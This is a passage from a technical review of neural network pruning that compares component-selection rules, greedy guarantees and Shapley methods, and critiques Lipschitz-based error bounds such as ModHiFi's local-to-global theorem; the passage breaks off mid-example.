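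In the cancelling layer, the contributions are $10u$, $-10u+v$ and $0.5w$, which sum to an output of $v+0.5w$ with an energy of 1.25. The first component has no overlap with the output and scores 0. The second scores 0.008 because its useful part, $v$, is small compared with the $-10u$ term, which the first component normally cancels. The third scores 0.2. Ranking therefore keeps the second and third components, for a fidelity of 0.208, while the first and second together would reach 0.8.

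Other scores make different mistakes. The table gives the fidelity of the set that each rule selects:

| Selection rule | Redundant layer, keep 2 | Redundant layer, keep 1 | Cancelling layer, keep 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible set | 1.000 | 0.877 | 0.800 |
| Singleton score | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.208 |
| Contribution energy | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.800 |
| Leave-one-out error | 1.000 | 0.123 | 0.800 |
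| Add the best component, re-score, repeat | 1.000 | 0.877 | 0.208 |
| Remove the least needed component, re-score, repeat | 1.000 | 0.877 | 0.800 |

Leave-one-out error fails if we delete both copies of $2u$ without recomputing the errors after the first deletion. Contribution energy works on the cancelling layer only because the cancelling pair happens to have a useful sum. If the second component were exactly $-10u$, ranking by contribution energy would keep two large components that sum to zero and remove the only one that matters.

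*Optimal Brain Compression* removes one component at a time and re-scores the rest after each removal. This method finds the best set in all three columns, but it is not generally guaranteed to do so after several removals.

### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Greedy selection starts with an empty set. At each step it tries adding each remaining component, refitting the compensation for each one, and keeps the component that raises fidelity most. It handles redundancy well because a second copy of a component already in the set does not raise fidelity.

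The guarantee for greedy selection comes from the theory of submodular functions, which have diminishing returns: adding a component to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. If a submodular function also never decreases as the set grows, greedy selection reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Subset fidelity never decreases, but it is not submodular. In the cancelling layer, adding the first component to an empty set gains nothing, while adding it after the second gains 0.79.

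Das and Kempe measure how far a function is from having diminishing returns with the submodularity ratio:

$$\gamma=\min_{L,\,S}\ \frac{\sum_{i\in S}\left[\mathrm{FS}(L\cup\{i\})-\mathrm{FS}(L)\right]}{\mathrm{FS}(L\cup S)-\mathrm{FS}(L)}$$

Here $L$ ranges over the subsets of the greedy solution, and $S$ over the sets of up to $k$ other components. The numerator adds up what the members of $S$ gain separately and the denominator is what they gain together. A value of 1 means diminishing returns, and a value near 0 means that some components are useful only in combination. The guarantee is then

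$$\mathrm{FS}(S_{\text{greedy}})\ \ge\ (1-e^{-\gamma})\,\mathrm{FS}(S^\star)$$

The proof bounds how much of the gap to the best fidelity each greedy step closes. At any step, adding all of $S^\star$ to the current set would close the whole gap. By the definition of $\gamma$, the separate gains of those $k$ components sum to at least $\gamma$ times the gap, so one of them must close at least a fraction $\gamma/k$ of it. The greedy choice closes at least that much. After $k$ steps, at most $(1-\gamma/k)^k$ of the original gap remains, which is no more than $e^{-\gamma}$.

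In the redundant layer, $\gamma=1$. In the cancelling layer, the first two components gain 0.008 separately and 0.8 together, so $\gamma=1/101$ and the theorem guarantees only 1% of the best fidelity. Greedy selection reaches 26% of it, 0.208 out of 0.8. It picks the third component first and misses the large gain from including the other two together.

Computing $\gamma$ is intractable, but it is at least the smallest eigenvalue found among all $2k\times2k$ blocks of $C$, the matrix of cosines between contributions, $C_{ij}=Q_{ij}/\sqrt{Q_{ii}Q_{jj}}$. Das and Kempe write their results for variables with mean 0 and variance 1, where $C$ is the correlation matrix, but the algebra is the same. This bound can be far below $\gamma$. In the redundant layer, the exact duplicate makes the smallest eigenvalue 0, while $\gamma$ is 1. Das and Kempe also found in experiments on regression data that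 the matrices were nearly singular but the ratios were much larger than the eigenvalues suggested.

Das and Kempe also prove a guarantee for ranking by singleton score, which they call the Oblivious algorithm:

$$\mathrm{FS}(S_{\text{top-}k})\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma_\varnothing}{\lambda_{\max}(C,k)}\,\mathrm{FS}(S^\star)$$

where $\gamma_\varnothing$ is the submodularity ratio with $L$ empty, and $\lambda_{\max}(C,k)$ is the largest eigenvalue of any $k\times k$ block of $C$. Without cross terms, both numbers are 1 and ranking is optimal, so the theorem of Kashyap and colleagues is a special case of this older result. The denominator can grow as large as $k$, its value when $k$ components are copies of each other.

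For the independent ReLU units, the guarantee for greedy selection is much stronger than the guarantee for ranking. Any two units have a cosine of $1/\pi$, or 0.318, whatever the size of their weights. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore 0.682 for blocks of every size, so greedy selection is guaranteed at least 49% of the best fidelity. The largest eigenvalue of a block of 100 is 32.5, so the guarantee for keeping the 100 top-ranked units is at most 3%. Both guarantees are for the worst case over all possible outgoing weights. If those weights are equal, the units are interchangeable and ranking loses nothing.

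### What greedy selection gains in practice

The same guarantee holds for the objective of El Halabi and colleagues, which adds up the regression problems of all output channels. They also show that after keeping $k$ of $n$ neurons, the remaining error is at most $e^{-\gamma k/n}$ of the original energy. This bound is loose, since even with $\gamma=1$ and every neuron kept, it allows an error of 37% of the original energy, when the true error is zero.

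Their experiments compare greedy selection with two scores that rank units separately. One multiplies activations by gradients and the other adds up the absolute sizes of a unit's outgoing weights. All methods used 512 training images and refitted the outgoing weights in the same way, without further training. These are some of the resulting accuracies, with the pruning times:

| Network and reduction in size | Greedy selection | Gradient score | Weight-size score |
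|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 16 times smaller | 90.3% (2 seconds) | 67.5% (under 1 second) | 88.2% (under 1 second) |
| ResNet56, 4 times smaller | 46.4% (74 minutes) | 50.4% (2 minutes) | 46.7% (2 minutes) |
| VGG11, 16 times smaller | 89.5% (23 hours) | 90.1% (1 minute) | 89.8% (1 minute) |

Greedy selection helped on LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. On the two larger networks it took far longer and brought no gain at these sizes. The ResNet56 row makes the gradient score look somewhat better than it is, because the network pruned with that score still needed more than twice as much computation as the greedily pruned one. Greedy selection tied with the weight-size score on ResNet56, which is a fairer comparison.

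Refitting the weights mattered much more than the choice of units. Without refitting, the greedy method's accuracy on LeNet fell from 90.3% to 12.8%, and the weight-size score's fell from 88.2% to 18.1%. With good refitting, even a mediocre selection may give high accuracy, because the kept units take over much of what the deleted ones did. The experiment shows how little careful selection can matter, but it doesn't test ModHiFi's own ranking, because neither of the scores it compares is the singleton score.

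El Halabi and colleagues did not optimize their code for speed. They describe a variant that tries only a random sample of candidates at each step, which gives nearly the same guarantee on average and needs far fewer evaluations.

*i-SpaSP* (Wolfe and Kyrillidis, 2021) saves time by choosing many neurons at once. To keep $s$ neurons, it scores all neurons in each round against the part of the output that the current set does not reproduce. It then adds the $2s$ highest-scoring neurons to the set, keeps the $s$ with the largest activations, and recomputes the missing part. It uses about 20 rounds regardless of $s$. On one block of ResNet34, this took around 10 seconds, compared with over 1,000 seconds for an earlier greedy method that adds neurons one by one according to the training loss.

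The error of i-SpaSP is guaranteed to shrink as a power of $s$, and faster when a few neurons account for most of the activation. This guarantee assumes that the outgoing weight matrix changes the squared length of any vector with up to $4s$ non-zero entries by at most 10%. In effect, the neurons' outgoing weight vectors must be nearly perpendicular to each other, which is possible only if the layer has at least $4s$ outputs. Wolfe and Kyrillidis leave it to future work to check whether trained networks meet this assumption.

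### Removing the overlap before scoring

Another remedy is to score quantities whose cross terms are zero, such as the residuals that Offergeld and colleagues use. These residuals do not overlap, so their scores add up exactly. Deleting units from the end of the order adds error equal to the sum of their scores, even after the remaining units have compensated as well as they can.

Principal component analysis also produces parts that do not overlap, but each principal component mixes all the units, so deleting one simplifies the weight matrix without removing any units. Here, each residual depends only on its own unit and earlier ones, so deleting the last residual deletes the last unit.

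The scores depend on the order of the components. In the cancelling layer, the order 1, 2, 3 gives scores of 0, 1 and 0.25. The reverse order gives 0.25 to component 3, 0.01 to component 2 and 0.99 to component 1. Both sets of scores sum to the output energy of 1.25, and both correctly predict the error from deleting components from the end of the order. But deleting the last component causes an error of 0.25 in the first order and 0.99 in the second. Finding the best order is as hard as the original problem, so sorting by leave-one-out score, as Offergeld and colleagues do, is only a heuristic.

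In the redundant layer, sorting by leave-one-out error puts the two copies last. The final copy gets a score of 0 and the one before it gets 16, out of a total of 18.25. The order is still wrong for keeping a single component, but we can now see from the scores, without recomputing anything, that deleting the second copy would do severe damage.

The most informative test of this idea is a comparison with LLM Surgeon, an earlier method for pruning language models. Offergeld and colleagues ran both methods with the same curvature estimates, ordering and compensation. The only difference was that LLM Surgeon selects units by their individual leave-one-out costs, while the new method selects them by the additive scores. Both can also prune in several rounds, or "shots", and recompute everything after each one. For LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.12 before pruning, the results were:

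| Rounds | Parameters removed | Perplexity with additive scores | Perplexity with individual costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.89 | 7,237 |
| 1 | 30% | 19.14 | 4,791 |
| 5 | 10% | 5.49 | 5.27 |
| 5 | 30% | 8.27 | 12.13 |
| 40 | 50% | 14.88 | 15.67 |

Pruning by individual scores in one round destroyed the model's performance even when only a tenth of the parameters were removed. The gap almost disappeared when pruning was spread over 40 rounds. This would be expected if the damage comes from removing units together when each was replaceable only because the others were still there. On the smaller OPT-125M, the additive scores gave the lower perplexity in 59 of 60 settings.

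The test's results depend on more than how each method ranks components within a layer. Both methods decide how much to prune in each layer by comparing estimated damage across the whole model, so a method that underestimates the damage in one layer will also prune too much of that layer. The scores also weight the output error by an estimate of how much it affects the loss, so they are not plain local reconstruction errors.

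### Interactions between layers and attention heads

The same problem arises with larger components such as whole layers. Two layers' contributions don't combine in a single sum, so researchers measure how layers interact by deleting them. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language model. Layers 27 and 10 did the least damage when deleted alone, and deleting both gave a perplexity of 15.4535. Deleting layers 10 and 11 gave a lower, and so better, perplexity of 15.4279. Re-testing every layer after the first deletion also led to the worse pair. The two perplexities differ by less than 0.2%, so the example shows that layers interact, but not that the interactions matter much.

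Their method uses the Shapley value from game theory. A layer's Shapley value is the average effect on performance of adding it to a set of other layers, taken over sets of all sizes. Computing it exactly would require testing every subset of layers, so Ding and colleagues measure the perplexity of a sample of pruned models, train a small network to predict the performance of the rest, and estimate the values from its predictions. They then delete the layers with the lowest values.

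After nine layers were removed from LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity on WikiText was 24.6 with the Shapley method, 27.5 with SLEB and 82.0 with ShortGPT. SLEB deletes layers one by one and re-scores them each time, while ShortGPT scores every layer once. Simple re-scoring therefore gave most of the improvement over ShortGPT, although the methods also differ in what they measure. SLEB did slightly better than the Shapley method when removing only three layers, and much better when removing twelve from Llama-3-8B (126.9 against 304.5).

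A Shapley value is still one number per component, and ranking by it can fail. In the cancelling layer, the three components have Shapley values of 0.396, 0.404 and 0.2, so ranking selects the right pair. In the redundant layer, the copies split the credit for $u$ and have values of 0.438 each, while the third component has 0.123. Ranking therefore keeps both copies, as ranking by the singleton score does.

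The evidence on attention heads is weaker. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reports that heads in the first layers of BERT and GPT-2 are highly redundant, based on the information they share about which word each attends to most. For BERT, nearly every pair shares about 6.215 nats, which is the maximum possible with the sample's 500 examples (ln 500). Two heads would reach this maximum even if they were unrelated, as long as each head's output was different for every example. The same ceiling would produce the negative three-way interactions that Bouchaffra takes as a sign of higher-order redundancy.

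Bouchaffra then prunes the lowest-scoring heads. Removing a fifth of GPT-2's heads this way raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal, the only alternative tested. The score adds the information a head shares with other heads to the head's own information, so it gives redundant heads higher scores, even though they are the ones pruning could remove most safely.

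### How far real layers are from zero cross terms

Kashyap and colleagues accept that their condition rarely holds exactly, and they rely on ModHiFi's results to justify ranking anyway. Their random search in ResNet-50 found sets containing a fifth of a layer's components that recover four fifths of the output energy, which gives a hint about the cross terms. Without cross terms, a random set of that size would recover a fifth of the energy on average, so the search could have found such sets only if a handful of components carried most of the energy. If the energy is not that concentrated, the components must overlap enough to replace each other.

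El Halabi and colleagues come closer to measuring overlap. Their guarantee requires every group of $2k$ units in a layer to be linearly independent. They use the rank of the activations to calculate the largest share of the layer that $k$ can be before some group must fail this condition. In most linear layers, and most layers of ResNet56, the limit was close to half of the units or higher. In three of VGG11's later convolutional layers, it was 6%, 3% and 1%. They attribute these low limits to overlap between neighboring image patches, so the limits partly reflect how convolutions process their input rather than similarity between channels.

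Offergeld and colleagues' predictions of the loss support the same conclusion. In the middle block of OPT-125M, the sum of LLM Surgeon's estimates for individual units matched the true increase in loss when they removed only a few units, but fell below it as they removed more. Such underestimates are a sign of redundancy, because LLM Surgeon estimates each unit's effect as if all its substitutes were still in place. The additive scores stayed closer to the true increase in five of the six weight matrices.

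None of these results measures the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ directly, but anyone who computes the compensation already has them. A simple check is to compare the sum of the kept set's singleton scores with the set's actual fidelity, since the two are equal when there are no cross terms. In the redundant layer, the two copies' scores sum to 1.753, but their joint fidelity is 0.877. In the cancelling layer, the best pair's scores sum to 0.008, but its joint fidelity is 0.8.

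## How far a local error can change the network's output

Even the best set of components usually leaves some error in the layer's output. Later layers can shrink or enlarge this error, and several theorems give upper bounds on how much they can enlarge it.

### The Lipschitz bound

These theorems rest on a property called Lipschitz continuity. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $L$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$,

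$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

The smallest such $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two points. The ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

When one function feeds another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. Suppose someone modifies layer $l$ of a network in which each layer feeds only the next. The modified layer still receives its original input, so the first difference appears in its output, which changes from $Y$ to $Y'$. Everything after that is a function of this output. If later layer $j$ has the constant $L_j$, squaring the inequality and averaging over inputs gives

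$$\mathbb{E}\,\|N(X)-N'(X)\|^2\ \le\ \Big(\prod_{j>l}L_j\Big)^2\ \mathbb{E}\,\|Y(X)-Y'(X)\|^2$$

where $N$ and $N'$ are the original and modified networks. The output error is at most the local reconstruction error times the squared product of the later constants.

For example, a network might have three layers of two channels each. The second layer multiplies its channels by 2 and 1, and the third multiplies them by 0.5 and 3. Their spectral norms are 2 and 3, so the multiplier in the bound is $(2\times3)^2=36$. Deleting component A from the first layer lowers that layer's first channel by 2, and deleting component B lowers its second channel by 1. All the values are positive, so the ReLUs have no effect.

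| | Intact | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of layer 1 | (5, 3) | (3, 3) | (5, 2) |
| Output of layer 2 | (10, 3) | (6, 3) | (10, 2) |
| Output of layer 3 | (5, 9) | (3, 9) | (5, 6) |
| Local reconstruction error | | 4 | 1 |
| Output error | | 4 | 9 |
| Bound on the output error | | 144 | 36 |

The bound holds in both cases, but it is 36 times too high for A and 4 times too high for B. It assumes that each layer stretches the error by that layer's maximum factor. Here the second layer stretches the first channel most and the third layer stretches the second channel most, so no error is stretched by the maximum factor in both layers. Together the two layers multiply the channels by 1 and 3, so their joint constant is 3, which would give bounds of 36 and 9.

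Researchers still use the product of norms because it is easy to compute. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) traces it to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular such bound for large networks, but warns that it can be far too conservative. For a small image classifier in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the product was 727, while the largest stretch measured on data was 19.28. The true constant may be higher than 19.28, because measurements on a sample can miss the worst case, but if it is close to that, the bound on the squared error is about 1,400 times too high.

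Training can widen the gap between the upper and lower bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) tracked three ResNet-50 networks over 90 passes through ImageNet. From the 60th pass onward, the upper bound grew roughly as the 7.3rd power of the number of passes, and a lower bound measured on 200,000 images grew roughly as the square root. At those rates, the upper bound rose about 19-fold over the last 30 passes and the lower bound rose about 22%.

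### Errors from several layers at once

Pruning usually changes many layers, so errors enter at many points. Dong and colleagues proved a bound for this case in 2017, for feed-forward networks with ReLUs. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the square root of the local reconstruction error in layer $k$, and let $\hat W_j$ be the weights of layer $j$ after pruning. For a network with $K$ layers,

$$\sqrt{\text{output error}}\ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{K}\|\hat W_j\|_F\Big)\,\varepsilon_k\ +\ \varepsilon_K$$

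Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The proof follows the error from layer to layer. At layer $j$, the difference from the original output has two sources. One is that the layer now receives an altered input, which contributes at most $\|\hat W_j\|_F$ times the error that arrives. The other is the pruning of the layer itself, which contributes at most $\varepsilon_j$. If $e_j$ is the accumulated error after layer $j$, then

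$$e_j\ \le\ \|\hat W_j\|_F\,e_{j-1}+\varepsilon_j$$

Applying this inequality repeatedly gives the theorem. Dong and colleagues compute each local error using the layer's original input because the inequality's first term already accounts for the altered input.

The bound adds the square roots of the squared errors, so pruning several layers together can cause a larger squared error than the sum of their individual squared errors. If pruning either of two layers alone causes a squared output error of 4, pruning both can cause a squared error of 16, since (√4 + √4)² = 16.

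The Frobenius norm makes the bound looser than the spectral norm would. A layer that rotates a vector of 1,000 numbers leaves the size of every error unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1. Its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{1000}$, so each such layer multiplies the bound on the squared error by 1,000.

Dong and colleagues accept that the product can be large, but argue that the network's output grows by the same factor, so the relative error would be about the same at the output as in the pruned layer. This might be true in a typical network, but it isn't guaranteed. The product of norms is only an upper limit on the output's growth, which may be far smaller, and the error and the signal can grow at different rates. In the three-layer example, deleting A causes a relative error of 34% in the first layer and 19% at the output, while deleting B causes 17% and 29%.

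### A guarantee for relative error

Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2019), in *SiPPing Neural Networks*, bound the relative error directly. Their guarantee has the form

$$\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\|f(x)\|$$

where $f$ is the original network and $\hat f$ the pruned one. It holds with high probability for a new input $x$, whereas the previous two bounds concern averages.

The method scores each weight by its sensitivity, the largest share of a neuron's weighted sum that the weight supplies for any input in a small sample. If all weights and activations are non-negative, deleting a set of weights changes the sum by at most a fraction equal to their total sensitivity times a constant that allows for unseen inputs. One version keeps the most sensitive weights. Another samples weights with probability proportional to their sensitivity and rescales the sampled weights so that the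 layer's output is correct on average.

Real layers contain both positive and negative terms, which can cancel. If the positive terms sum to 10 and the negative ones to −9, a 10% error in the positive part is as large as the whole output. Baykal and colleagues account for this cancellation with a factor called "sign complexity", and for the later layers with a "layer condition number", which measures how a relative error in one layer affects the relative error at the output. They describe the condition number as closely related to a Lipschitz constant, so their guarantee also depends on how much the later layers amplify errors.

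When trained networks were pruned and then retrained, the method with the guarantee performed about as well on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as deleting the smallest weights, which has no such guarantee.

### ModHiFi's local-to-global theorem

The theorem that Kashyap and colleagues use to justify subset fidelity is a version of the basic Lipschitz bound. If someone multiplies the contribution of component $i$ to channel $c$ by a factor $m_{ci}$, then

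$$\mathbb{E}\,\|N(X)-N'(X)\|^2\ \le\ \mathcal{O}\Big(\sum_c\mathbb{E}\,\big\|Y_c(X)-\sum_i m_{ci}A_{ci}(X)\big\|^2\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathcal{O}$ here means "at most some constant times". The proof assumes that every $m_{ci}$ is 0 or 1, but the argument works for any change to the layer's output, including compensation. The theorem and its proof need four conditions:

- The network is a chain, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it.
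- Only one layer changes, and all later layers keep their weights and normalization statistics.
- Each later layer is Lipschitz continuous on the activations it receives.
- The activations that enter each later layer almost surely have a length of at least some positive number $r$.

ModHiFi doesn't meet the second condition when it prunes an image classifier, because it changes many layers and then updates the BatchNorm statistics. ResNets and transformers don't meet the first condition, because their residual connections add a block's input to its output, which lets information bypass the block. A bound is still possible for such networks, but with a different constant.

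For convolutional networks, the constant in the proof is

$$C_l=\Big(\max_i\frac{\gamma_i^l}{\sigma_i^l}\Big)\,\eta^{K-l}\prod_{j>l}\|W^j\|_2\,\max_i\frac{|\gamma_i^j|}{\sigma_i^j}$$

where $\|W^j\|_2$ is the spectral norm of layer $j$, $\eta$ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, and $\gamma_i/\sigma_i$ is BatchNorm's learned scale for channel $i$ divided by the stored spread of the channel's activations. The version for transformers drops the first factor and replaces each $\sigma_i^j$ with the minimum length $r^j$.

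The first inequality in the proof multiplies the local error by the product of the Lipschitz constants, but it should use the square of that product. The inequality fails for component B, whose output error is 9, while the unsquared product times its local error is only 6. A later line correctly uses $C_l^2$. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, because $\mathcal{O}$ omits the constant.

Kashyap and colleagues also write that the constant depends only on the model's architecture, not on the data distribution, but their formulas contradict this. The weights and the $\gamma$ values come from training, $\sigma$ comes from the activations that the training data produced, and $r$ depends on the inputs. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore have very different constants.

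### Normalization in transformers

Most language models use LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which rescale each token's activation vector to a standard length. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. Rescaling can greatly enlarge small differences between vectors near zero. For example, the vectors (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are 0.002 apart, but after rescaling to length 1 they are 2 apart.

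Kashyap and colleagues prove that if two vectors both have a length of at least $r$, rescaling them to length 1 stretches the distance between them by at most a factor of $1/r$. To find out how small $r$ is in practice, they ran 100 samples from Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, through several trained models. The minimum length ranged from about 0.2 to 60 across models and layers, and tended to be greater in deeper layers. The largest value of $1/r$ was therefore about 5, which is reassuring for a single layer, but 100 samples can't establish a minimum that holds almost surely for all inputs. The factors also multiply across layers, so ten layers with $r=0.2$ would contribute a factor of almost ten million to the constant.

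The proof compares activations in the original network with activations in the modified one, so both need a length of at least $r$. The theorem imposes this condition only on the original network. Suppose $r=1$ and a modification changes a vector from (1, 0) to (−0.01, 0). The two vectors are 1.01 apart before rescaling and 2 apart afterwards, so the distance between them grows by more than a factor of $1/r = 1$.

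There is a simple repair. If only the original vector $x$ has a length of at least $r$, then for any non-zero vector $y$ the triangle inequality gives

$$\Big\|\frac{x}{\|x\|}-\frac{y}{\|y\|}\Big\|\ \le\ \frac{\|x-y\|}{\|x\|}+\frac{\big|\,\|y\|-\|x\|\,\big|}{\|x\|}\ \le\ \frac{2}{r}\,\|x-y\|$$

The theorem then holds without any condition on the lengths in the modified network, but its constant doubles at every normalization layer. Llama-2-7B has 65 such layers, and sixty doublings are enough to multiply the constant by about $10^{18}$.

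The formula also leaves out a factor of $\sqrt d$. Kashyap and colleagues define normalization as rescaling a vector to length 1 and then multiplying by $\gamma$. Standard implementations instead rescale so that the average squared entry is 1, which gives a vector of $d$ numbers a length of $\sqrt d$. For Llama-2-7B, where $d$ is 4,096, this makes each normalization layer's constant 64 times larger, unless $\gamma$ is redefined to include the factor. Standard implementations also add a small number to the average squared entry before taking the square root, which makes the layer Lipschitz continuous even at zero, although with a large constant.

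### Attention and residual connections

Kashyap and colleagues cite a corollary as evidence that well-trained transformers are Lipschitz continuous, but it covers only the normalization layers. Kim and colleagues proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

A sequence of three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number, and let the values be 0, $s$ and $-s$. The attention score between two tokens is the product of their values, and the output for a token is the average of all the values, weighted by the exponentials of its scores. The first token has a score of 0 with every token, so it weights them equally and its output is 0. If its value rises slightly above 0, its attention shifts from $-s$ toward $s$. The rate at which its output changes is

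$$\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2s^2}{3}$$

For $s=10$ the rate is 67, and for $s=100$ it is 6,667. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily large, so can the rate.

If the inputs have a limited size, the constant is finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a proof by Castin and colleagues that single-head attention is Lipschitz continuous when its inputs lie within a ball of fixed radius, and notes that real inputs are always bounded. This kind of constant is local: *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) defines it as the largest norm of the function's derivative matrix over a chosen region. It can still be large. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. For one variant of attention in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), the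 bound is 1 if all the input vectors have length 1, and otherwise

$$\max\big(1,\ \|v\|\,\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big)$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values that attention combines.

Kashyap and colleagues' conclusion about transformers is probably still right. In most current language models, a normalization layer just before attention limits the size of attention's inputs, whatever the earlier layers output. With the repaired normalization bound and a fixed maximum sequence length, every part of the network then has a finite constant. But the formula for $C_l$ has no term for attention, so it does not give a transformer's constant.

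Kashyap and colleagues' result does not conflict with *LipsFormer* (2023), although they present it as a contradiction. In that paper, Qi and colleagues correctly state that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz continuous over all inputs. They replace it with a version based on cosine similarity, which is Lipschitz continuous as long as its weights are bounded.

The formula for $C_l$ also has no term for residual connections. A block with a residual connection computes $x+f(x)$, and its constant can be as large as 1 plus the constant of $f$. Suppose that each $f$ in a stack of 32 blocks halves its input, so its constant is 0.5. Each block then multiplies errors by 1.5, and the whole stack multiplies them by about 431,000. Multiplying only the constants of $f$ gives about $2\times10^{-10}$, which would mean that errors almost vanish. Without the residual term, $C_l$ is not a valid upper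 bound for a transformer or a ResNet.

LipsFormer controls this growth by design. It multiplies each $f$ by a small factor, and if that factor is 1 divided by the number of blocks $n$, the bound for the whole network is

$$\Big(1+\frac{\kappa}{n}\Big)^n\le e^{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest constant of any $f$. The bound then no longer grows with depth. Ordinary transformers don't have this scaling, so their bounds can grow exponentially with the number of blocks.

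### The size of the constant

Kashyap and colleagues computed the constants from their proof for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found values up to about $10^{38}$. They describe the plotted quantity as $C_l$, but the multiplier in the bound is $C_l^2$, so if they did not square the values before plotting, the multiplier reaches about $10^{76}$. Even a multiplier of $10^{38}$ makes the bound useless as a guarantee, because the local error would have to be below $10^{-38}$ to ensure an output error below 1.

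They also deleted random sets of contributions from one layer of the same network and found that the actual ratio of output error to local error was between 10 and 50. At these ratios, a local error of 0.02 would produce an output error of at most 1.

These ratios support the claim that local errors stay manageable much better than the theorem does, but they are averages over inputs for random deletions, not a bound. ModHiFi selects its deletions and then compensates for them, so the remaining error may point in directions that later layers treat differently from errors caused by random deletions. The ratios are also computed from absolute errors, so they depend on the typical size of each layer's activations, which makes layers harder to compare.

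Kashyap and colleagues reply that their algorithm never uses the constants. They call the theorem "a motivating principle, not an operational tool" and rely on experiments to show that fidelity predicts the effect of removing components. This is a fair defense of the algorithm, which would perform the same without the theorem. But the paper's conclusion calls subset fidelity a "rigorous proxy" for component importance, and the theorem does not support that description.

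### Why an upper bound cannot rank components

If the constant is small enough, the bound could show that a deletion is harmless. For example, if the constant is 50 and the local error is 0.001, the output error is at most 0.05. A large local error doesn't show that a deletion is harmful, because it may not affect the output at all. If the third layer in the example multiplied its first channel by 0 instead of 0.5, deleting component A would still cause a local error of 4, but the network's output would not change.

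Proving that a large local error must change the network's output requires a positive lower bound on the fraction of every error that later layers preserve. Ordinary networks have no such bound, because ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero and a layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some differences between its inputs.

The bound also doesn't rank components correctly by their effect on the output. Every component within a layer has the same constant, so ranking by the bound is the same as ranking by local error. In the example, A ranks first because its bound is 144 and B's is 36, although deleting B damages the output more. The constants differ between layers, so a local score that ignores them doesn't rank components in the order of their bounds.

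When Dong and colleagues compared two pruning methods on the middle layer of a LeNet digit classifier, a larger local error sometimes came with fewer mistakes by the network and sometimes with more. Net-Trim kept 19% of the weights and left a relative local error of 0.13, and the network misclassified 13.24% of digits. Dong and colleagues' own method kept only 3.4% of the weights and left a local error of 0.70, yet the network misclassified slightly fewer digits, 11.34%. When both methods kept 7.4% of the weights, the network misclassified 4.56% of digits with a local error of 0.37 and 28.45% with a local error of 0.62.

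*Preserving Deep Representations in One-Shot Pruning* (Lucas and Mazumder, 2024) addresses this problem by also measuring the error further along the network. When the method prunes a layer, it adjusts the remaining weights to minimize the squared error in that layer's output plus the squared errors after each of the next $K$ operations. With $K=0$ this is an ordinary local objective. Larger values of $K$ gave more accurate pruned networks in tests on ResNet20 and ResNet50, but took longer to compute. The method needs no labels, but it needs gradients through the next $K$ operations.

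This gain requires nonlinear functions between layers when the pruning removes whole components. If a pruned linear layer fed only other linear layers, least-squares compensation would minimize the output error for the components kept. The remaining error has an average inner product of zero with every kept activation, so adjusting the kept weights further could not cancel any of it, even after later layers had transformed it. The choice of which components to keep would still depend on the later layers, as with components A and B.

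### Fidelity and the total error

Subset fidelity is also one step removed from the error in the theorem. Fidelity is a share of each channel's energy, while the theorem adds up absolute errors over all channels. If channel $c$ has energy $E_c$ and the kept set has fidelity $\mathrm{FS}_c$ there, the total local error after compensation is

$$\sum_c E_c\,(1-\mathrm{FS}_c)$$

For a single channel, raising the fidelity always lowers this error. For a whole layer, the error depends most on fidelity in the channels with the most energy. Suppose a layer has two channels with energies of 100 and 1. One set of components has fidelities of 0.9 and 0.2 on these channels, and another has 0.6 and 0.9. The second set has the higher average fidelity, but it leaves an error of 40.1, compared with 10.8 for the first.

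ModHiFi selects the same number of components for every channel, regardless of the channel's energy, so it doesn't minimize the sum in its theorem. El Halabi and colleagues' objective weights each channel's fidelity by its energy, which matches the theorem more closely. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the channels with the most energy matter most to the network's output, since later layers may amplify a weak channel and suppress a strong one.

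## Why errors of equal size can change the loss by different amounts

A Lipschitz bound treats all errors of the same size alike, but the later layers of a network respond strongly to errors in some directions and barely at all to errors in others. A Taylor expansion of the loss describes this difference. For one input, let $e$ be the error in a layer's output, $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, and $H$ the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves as the output changes. For a small error, the change in the loss is

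$$\Delta L\approx g^\top e+\tfrac12\,e^\top H\,e$$

The local reconstruction error is the average of $e^\top e$, which contains neither $g$ nor $H$.

Suppose the gradient is zero and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

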